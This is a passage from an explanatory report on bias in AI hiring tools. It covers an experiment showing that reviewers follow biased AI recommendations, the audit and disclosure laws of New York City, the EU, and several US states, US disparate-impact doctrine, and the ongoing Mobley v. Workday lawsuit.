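The researchers recruited people online in the United States and analysed 1,526 decisions by 528 of them. For each decision, a participant had four minutes to read five men's résumés and choose three for interview. Two of the men were White, two were from one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic), and these four were about equally qualified. The fifth was unqualified, so anyone who didn't choose him had to pick two men from one group and one from the other. The jobs ranged from housekeeper to nurse practitioner.

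Each participant first chose candidates without AI, then with neutral, moderately biased and severely biased sets of simulated recommendations, in random order. The moderate bias either matched or reversed the preference for White candidates that the researchers measured in real embedding models. The severely biased set contained only White candidates or only non-White candidates.

The table shows how often the AI favoured White candidates, and how often participants chose two White candidates and one other.

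| Recommendations | High-status jobs: AI | High-status jobs: reviewers | Low-status jobs: AI | Low-status jobs: reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49.3% | – | 41.4% |
| Neutral | 50.0% | 48.8% | 50.0% | 53.7% |
| Moderately favour White candidates | 73.7% | 75.0% | 76.5% | 70.4% |
| Moderately favour the others | 26.3% | 25.0% | 23.5% | 22.7% |
| Only White candidates | 100% | 90.4% | 100% | 84.8% |
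| Only the others | 0% | 9.3% | 0% | 13.8% |

Without AI, participants showed no significant racial preference. With moderately biased advice, their choices did not differ significantly from the AI's. They resisted severe bias a little, but still followed it in about 85% to 91% of decisions. The direction of the bias made little difference, so reviewers would probably also follow a model's preference for Black candidates.

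Even among people who called the recommendations poor, advice to interview only non-White candidates for high-status jobs reduced the chance of a mostly White selection by 44.6 percentage points. Hiring experience made no clear difference.

Two features of the experiment favour this result. The four main candidates were about equal, so participants lost nothing by following the AI, and using it to break a tie was reasonable. The AI also never recommended the unqualified man, so we don't know whether people would have accepted a plainly bad recommendation. Participants chose him anyway in 15% of decisions, which suggests that some were reading carelessly. The researchers excluded these decisions. Professional recruiters with more time and a stake in the outcome might do better. But a small bias has the most effect on close decisions, and a reviewer who looks at one shortlist at a time can't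 easily see a pattern that runs across hundreds.

The researchers also had some participants first take an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people link racial groups with high or low status. Taking the test first appeared to make participants select candidates who went against the stereotype about 13% more often, and the University of Washington (2025) suggested that companies might include such tests in their training. The evidence is thin, because no direct comparison between taking the test before and after choosing candidates was significant, and people's test scores did not predict their choices. Aylin Caliskan, one of the researchers, said that responsibility should not rest only on the people who use AI.

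A company can therefore truthfully claim that a human makes the final decision even if the model largely determines the result. In an essay for Brookings, the researchers argue that rules requiring a human in the loop are inadequate for this reason. The ICO's findings support their argument: British employers' "support" tools were in effect making the decisions alone. Reviewers who see only the people above a cut-off also can't reconsider anyone below it.

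To check whether human reviewers correct a model's bias, a company can hide the model's recommendation from them for a random sample of applications, including some the model rejected. If reviewers advance two groups at equal rates when they can't see the recommendation, but at rates ten percentage points apart when they can, they are passing on the model's bias. The company can also plant a few bad recommendations, such as an applicant without a required licence, and count how many the reviewers catch. If they miss most of them, it might help to have reviewers record their own judgment before they see the model's, and the company can repeat the test to find out.

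## Reporting an audit: legal duties and use in court

The law may require an employer to publish its audit results, keep them for a regulator or give them to the lawyers of someone it rejected. The rules differ a lot from place to place, and several changed in 2026.

### New York City's published audits

Under Local Law 144, which New York City began enforcing in July 2023, an employer or employment agency may use an automated tool to screen candidates only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The auditor must not have helped build or use the tool and must have no financial interest in the employer or vendor. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool.

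The summary gives the source of the data, the number of applicants, and the selection rate and impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. It also states how many applicants had no recorded sex or race. If the tool produces scores, the auditor counts everyone above the median as selected, whatever cut-off the employer uses. This can hide a large gap among the highest scorers. In the earlier example of two groups whose average scores differed by a fifth of a standard deviation, the published ratio would be about 0.85, even if the employer's strict cut-off produced a true ratio of 0.58.

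The ratios leave out age and disability. They take no account of qualifications, and employers need not break them down by job, so they can hide the same kind of gap that pymetrics's pooled figures did. The law also sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although the figure would be useful evidence for anyone who wanted to sue.

Many employers publish no audit. New York City's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other evidence. Employers judge this for themselves, so an employer that treats the score as one factor among several can conclude that the law doesn't apply. *Null Compliance*, a 2024 study of 391 employers, found only 18 published audits. Because the rules define covered tools so narrowly, the researchers couldn't tell how many of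 the other employers were breaking the law.

The city has done little to check whether companies comply. The New York State Comptroller reported in December 2025 that the responsible department had received only two complaints in two years. Three quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline were misdirected. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*), but they are a weak deterrent if the city doesn't check for violations.

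### Documentation under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act classifies systems that filter applications, evaluate candidates or target job advertisements as high-risk. Their developers must examine the training and test data for likely biases. They must also write technical documentation that covers potentially discriminatory effects and includes signed test reports. This documentation is for regulators, so applicants in Europe won't see impact ratios on an employer's website.

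Employers that use such a system must monitor it, assign competent people to oversee it, keep its logs for at least six months and tell applicants they are using it. If a decision significantly affects an applicant, the applicant can ask what role the system played. Fines for breaking these rules can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The duties for hiring systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. Existing laws on discrimination and data protection apply in the meantime.

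The Act also relaxes the EU's general ban on recording sensitive data such as ethnicity or health. It lets developers of high-risk systems process such data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough. They must also restrict access to the data and delete it once they have corrected the bias. Sex and age are not in this specially protected category, so they are easier to record.

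Dating apps are not on the high-risk list, so the original permission would not have helped Breeze measure how often it showed dark-skinned users. The Omnibus extends the permission to other systems and to the companies that use them, which may allow such a check.

### California, Colorado and Illinois

None of these three states requires a published audit like New York City's. California's civil-rights regulations have explicitly applied the state's discrimination law to automated hiring tools since October 2025, and they require employers to keep relevant records for four years. An employer accused of discrimination can cite its bias testing, and a court can consider how good and recent the tests were and what the employer did about the results. This gives employers a reason to audit, but ignoring a bad result could count against them. Separate privacy rules on automated decisions, including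 requirements to notify applicants, take effect for many businesses in January 2027.

Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in a way that has a discriminatory effect, or from using ZIP codes as a proxy for protected groups. Employers must also notify people when AI is used in hiring. Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 that would have required impact assessments, but postponed it and then replaced it in May 2026. The replacement, due to take effect on January 1, 2027, relies mainly on notices, explanations of adverse decisions and a chance to ask for human review.

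A Connecticut law that took effect in October 2026 bars employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims, Mills reports.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

US federal law recognises two main kinds of employment discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected attribute, and the person suing usually has to prove intent. Disparate impact means that a seemingly neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group, whatever the employer intended. A paired test is more natural evidence of disparate treatment, while an impact ratio is more natural evidence of disparate impact. But a paired test can't prove intent by itself, since the employer may not have known that its software responded to names.

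A disparate-impact case under Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act, has three steps. The applicant must first show that a particular practice causes a significant gap. The employer can then defend the practice by proving that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an equally effective practice with a smaller gap. Age cases are easier for employers, who need only show that they relied on a reasonable factor other than age.

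On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281 against disparate-impact liability. The order directs the EEOC to stop bringing disparate-impact cases and to dismiss those already in court, according to Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). The agency closed its pending disparate-impact complaints in autumn 2025. On June 9, 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel issued an opinion that the EEOC's reading of the law is unconstitutional. Former EEOC leaders replied that the opinion relies on a concurrence by Justice Scalia in *Ricci* that no other justice joined, according to Husch Blackwell.

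The EEOC also plans to rescind the Uniform Guidelines, the source of the four-fifths rule. According to National Law Review, the agency's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, effective January 2027. The agency does not appear to have issued the rule by early December.

An executive order can't repeal a statute, and Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991. Applicants can therefore still sue, but they must first file a complaint with the EEOC. States can also enforce their own laws, some of which cover disparate impact. For this reason, Constangy's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026), written for employers, advises them to keep monitoring. The main loss for applicants is the help of a federal agency with the power to demand an employer's records and the budget to analyse them.

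### Why group targets are legally risky

In the United States, re-ranking candidates towards a target share for each group to close a gap could be disparate treatment, because Title VII also protects White people and men. The Supreme Court confirmed in *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025) that members of majority groups need no extra evidence to bring such a claim. Congress has also banned employers from adjusting scores on employment tests, or using different cut-offs, by race or sex. Re-ranking of the kind LinkedIn introduced leaves the scores unchanged but still moves people up or down because of their sex, so an employer that built its shortlist that way would be taking a considerable legal risk.

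Under *Ricci*, the case about New Haven's firefighters, an employer may take race into account to avoid disparate impact only if it has a strong basis in evidence that it would otherwise be liable. An impact ratio below 0.8 is not enough, because the employer would also need evidence that the practice was unrelated to the job, or that the employer had refused an equally good alternative with a smaller gap between groups.

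Employers also lost a defence on June 29, 2026, when the EEOC rescinded its 1979 guidelines on affirmative action. They can no longer defend themselves by showing that they relied on the guidelines in good faith, according to Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026). Dropping a criterion that the job doesn't need, such as credit for rowing, is much safer than re-ranking candidates because the new rule is the same for everyone.

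### Mobley v. Workday

The most important American test of these rules is a lawsuit against Workday, whose software thousands of employers use to collect and process applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, filed it in February 2023. His allegations appear in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform from 2017 and never got one. He alleges that Hewlett Packard Enterprise rejected him for a job with much the same requirements as the contract work he was already doing there, and that another company rejected his 12:55 a.m. application within an hour.

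Workday argued that discrimination law didn't cover it because it only supplies software. The court dismissed Mobley's first complaint but allowed him to amend it, and on July 12, 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the main claims proceed. She rejected his argument that Workday was an employment agency, since he had not adequately alleged that it finds workers for employers. But the law defines "employer" to include an employer's agents. Lin reasoned that employers who let Workday's software reject or advance applicants have delegated part of hiring to Workday, and that it doesn't matter that software does the agent's work.

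The judge tested Workday's position with a hypothetical vendor whose tool secretly rejects everyone who attended a historically Black college. The employers wouldn't know, so they couldn't be liable for intentional discrimination, and nobody would be unless the vendor was liable as an agent. This is a strong argument for some vendor liability, but it doesn't settle whether Workday's customers delegated anything. At that stage the judge had to assume Mobley's allegations were true. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) reports that she dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination and that the case continued on disparate impact.

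Four more people over 40 then joined him. Lin's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, May 16, 2025) allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which people have to opt into. It covers people aged 40 and over who applied through Workday since September 24, 2020 and were "denied employment recommendations". Workday had warned that the collective might include hundreds of millions of people. Lin answered that "allegedly widespread discrimination is not a basis for denying notice". The standard at this stage is low, and a Workday spokesperson told KEYT that the ruling "relies on allegations, not evidence".

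On March 6, 2026, Judge Lin held that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age law, according to Bussing's *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*. Two federal appeals courts in other circuits have held that they can't, so this question could decide the age claim on appeal. Workday asked to appeal the question immediately, and Lin refused in July, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

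*California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, gives a detailed account of the June 22 ruling on claims under California law. Lin let these claims proceed because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters. Under California law, an agent is directly liable for its own conduct, so the applicants don't have to show that Workday's customers are liable too. HR Dive adds that a cancer survivor with asthma can also proceed with a claim that the software used medical leave and patterns of treatment and recovery as proxies for disability. Lin dismissed an Asian American plaintiff's race claim and struck a theory that Workday was liable as a direct employer, because the plaintiffs had added both without permission.

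On September 14 the plaintiffs asked the court to certify a class action covering race, sex, age and disability. They allege that Workday trains its AI on data about employers' existing staff and so reproduces past bias (Columbus' BIN 1230, *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, 2026, citing Reuters). Workday disputes this and says its tools assess qualifications. On November 10 it opposed the class action and asked the court to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. The court is scheduled to hear both requests on March 9, 2027. No court has yet decided whether Workday's software discriminates.

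### Whom did the software score?

Workday's customers can turn its AI features on or off. One feature, Candidate Skills Match, compares the skills in an application with those in the job posting and reports the match as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low", or as pending or impossible to score. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that Workday argues in its November filings that there is no evidence its AI scored the overwhelming majority of the 15,000 people. For those it did score, someone still has to decide what counts as a denied recommendation. Lin said in 2025 that a "low" score could qualify and left open whether anything else below "strong" would.

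Workday also argues that the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had turned on a challenged feature as from the nearly 500 that had not. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because most applications fail with or without those features. According to testimony the plaintiffs cite, employers made about 27 million offers on 356 million applications through Workday in 2024, or about one offer for every 13 applications.

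Suppose employers without the feature advance 10% of younger applicants and 9% of older ones, while employers with it advance 10% and 7%. The older group's impact ratio is then 0.9 without the feature and 0.7 with it. Employers without the feature reject 91% of older applicants and those with it reject 93%, so the applicants' individual accounts would sound almost identical. Comparing employers is a good idea, but it requires selection rates by age.

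### Did the model or the employer decide?

Workday says that it is a vendor and that recruiters at each employer, not Workday, choose whom to reject. If so, a court might have to judge job by job whether it acted as an agent, which would make a class action impractical. The plaintiffs point to rejections in the middle of the night, when recruiters were unlikely to be reading applications. These rejections suggest automation but not necessarily AI, because a wrong answer to an employer's yes-or-no question can also end an application immediately.

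Software can still influence a hiring decision when a recruiter is involved. Lin accepted in 2025 that software can participate in a decision without rejecting anyone automatically. In the experiment by Wilson, Sim and colleagues, people reviewing five candidates mostly followed biased recommendations. To know whether recruiters at Workday's customers did the same, the plaintiffs would need records of what those recruiters saw and whether they opened low-scored applications.

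Workday adds that two companies built the three features in dispute, trained them on different data and left each customer to configure them. The pymetrics results give this argument some support, since gaps varied a lot between positions even though one vendor had trained all the models. But they also show that one vendor's method can produce gaps at many employers.

### Missing data and secret tests

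The biggest weakness in the age claim is that the data the plaintiffs obtained doesn't include age. By Workday's account, their expert therefore did not analyze age and declined to give an opinion on causation. Without age, nobody can calculate a selection rate for people over 40. The plaintiffs could estimate age from graduation dates. In an earlier case against Google, a court allowed those dates to be used to identify people who should receive notice. Mobley's résumé, for example, lists his graduation year as 1995. But many people leave the date off, and some graduate late. As with inferred race, such errors would usually make a real gap look smaller.

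Better evidence probably exists, but on May 29, 2026 a magistrate judge refused to make Workday hand over two important parts of it: the company's own bias tests and its customers' applicant data. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data* that attorney-client privilege protects the tests because Workday's lawyers chose the data and used the results to give legal advice. Workday did not lose that protection by mentioning the testing in a public fact sheet. The judge also found that Workday does not control its customers' applicant data, although some of those customers had told the plaintiffs to get it from Workday.

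Workday has to hand over the workforce reports it files with the government, since it uses the same AI tools for its own hiring. The reports could show whether Workday knew of possible disparities. But the standard federal report counts employees by race and sex, not age, and does not cover rejected applicants.

The ruling gives companies a reason to run audits through their lawyers. But a company that wants to defend itself in court with a good result will generally have to disclose the test behind it, and a New York City audit is public from the start. An employer could keep a confidential legal review separate from its routine monitoring. The routine records should include whether each AI feature was on, which version scored each applicant, what the recruiter saw, and who or what rejected the applicant. Employers should collect age, race and sex through a voluntary form that neither the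 model nor the recruiter can see.
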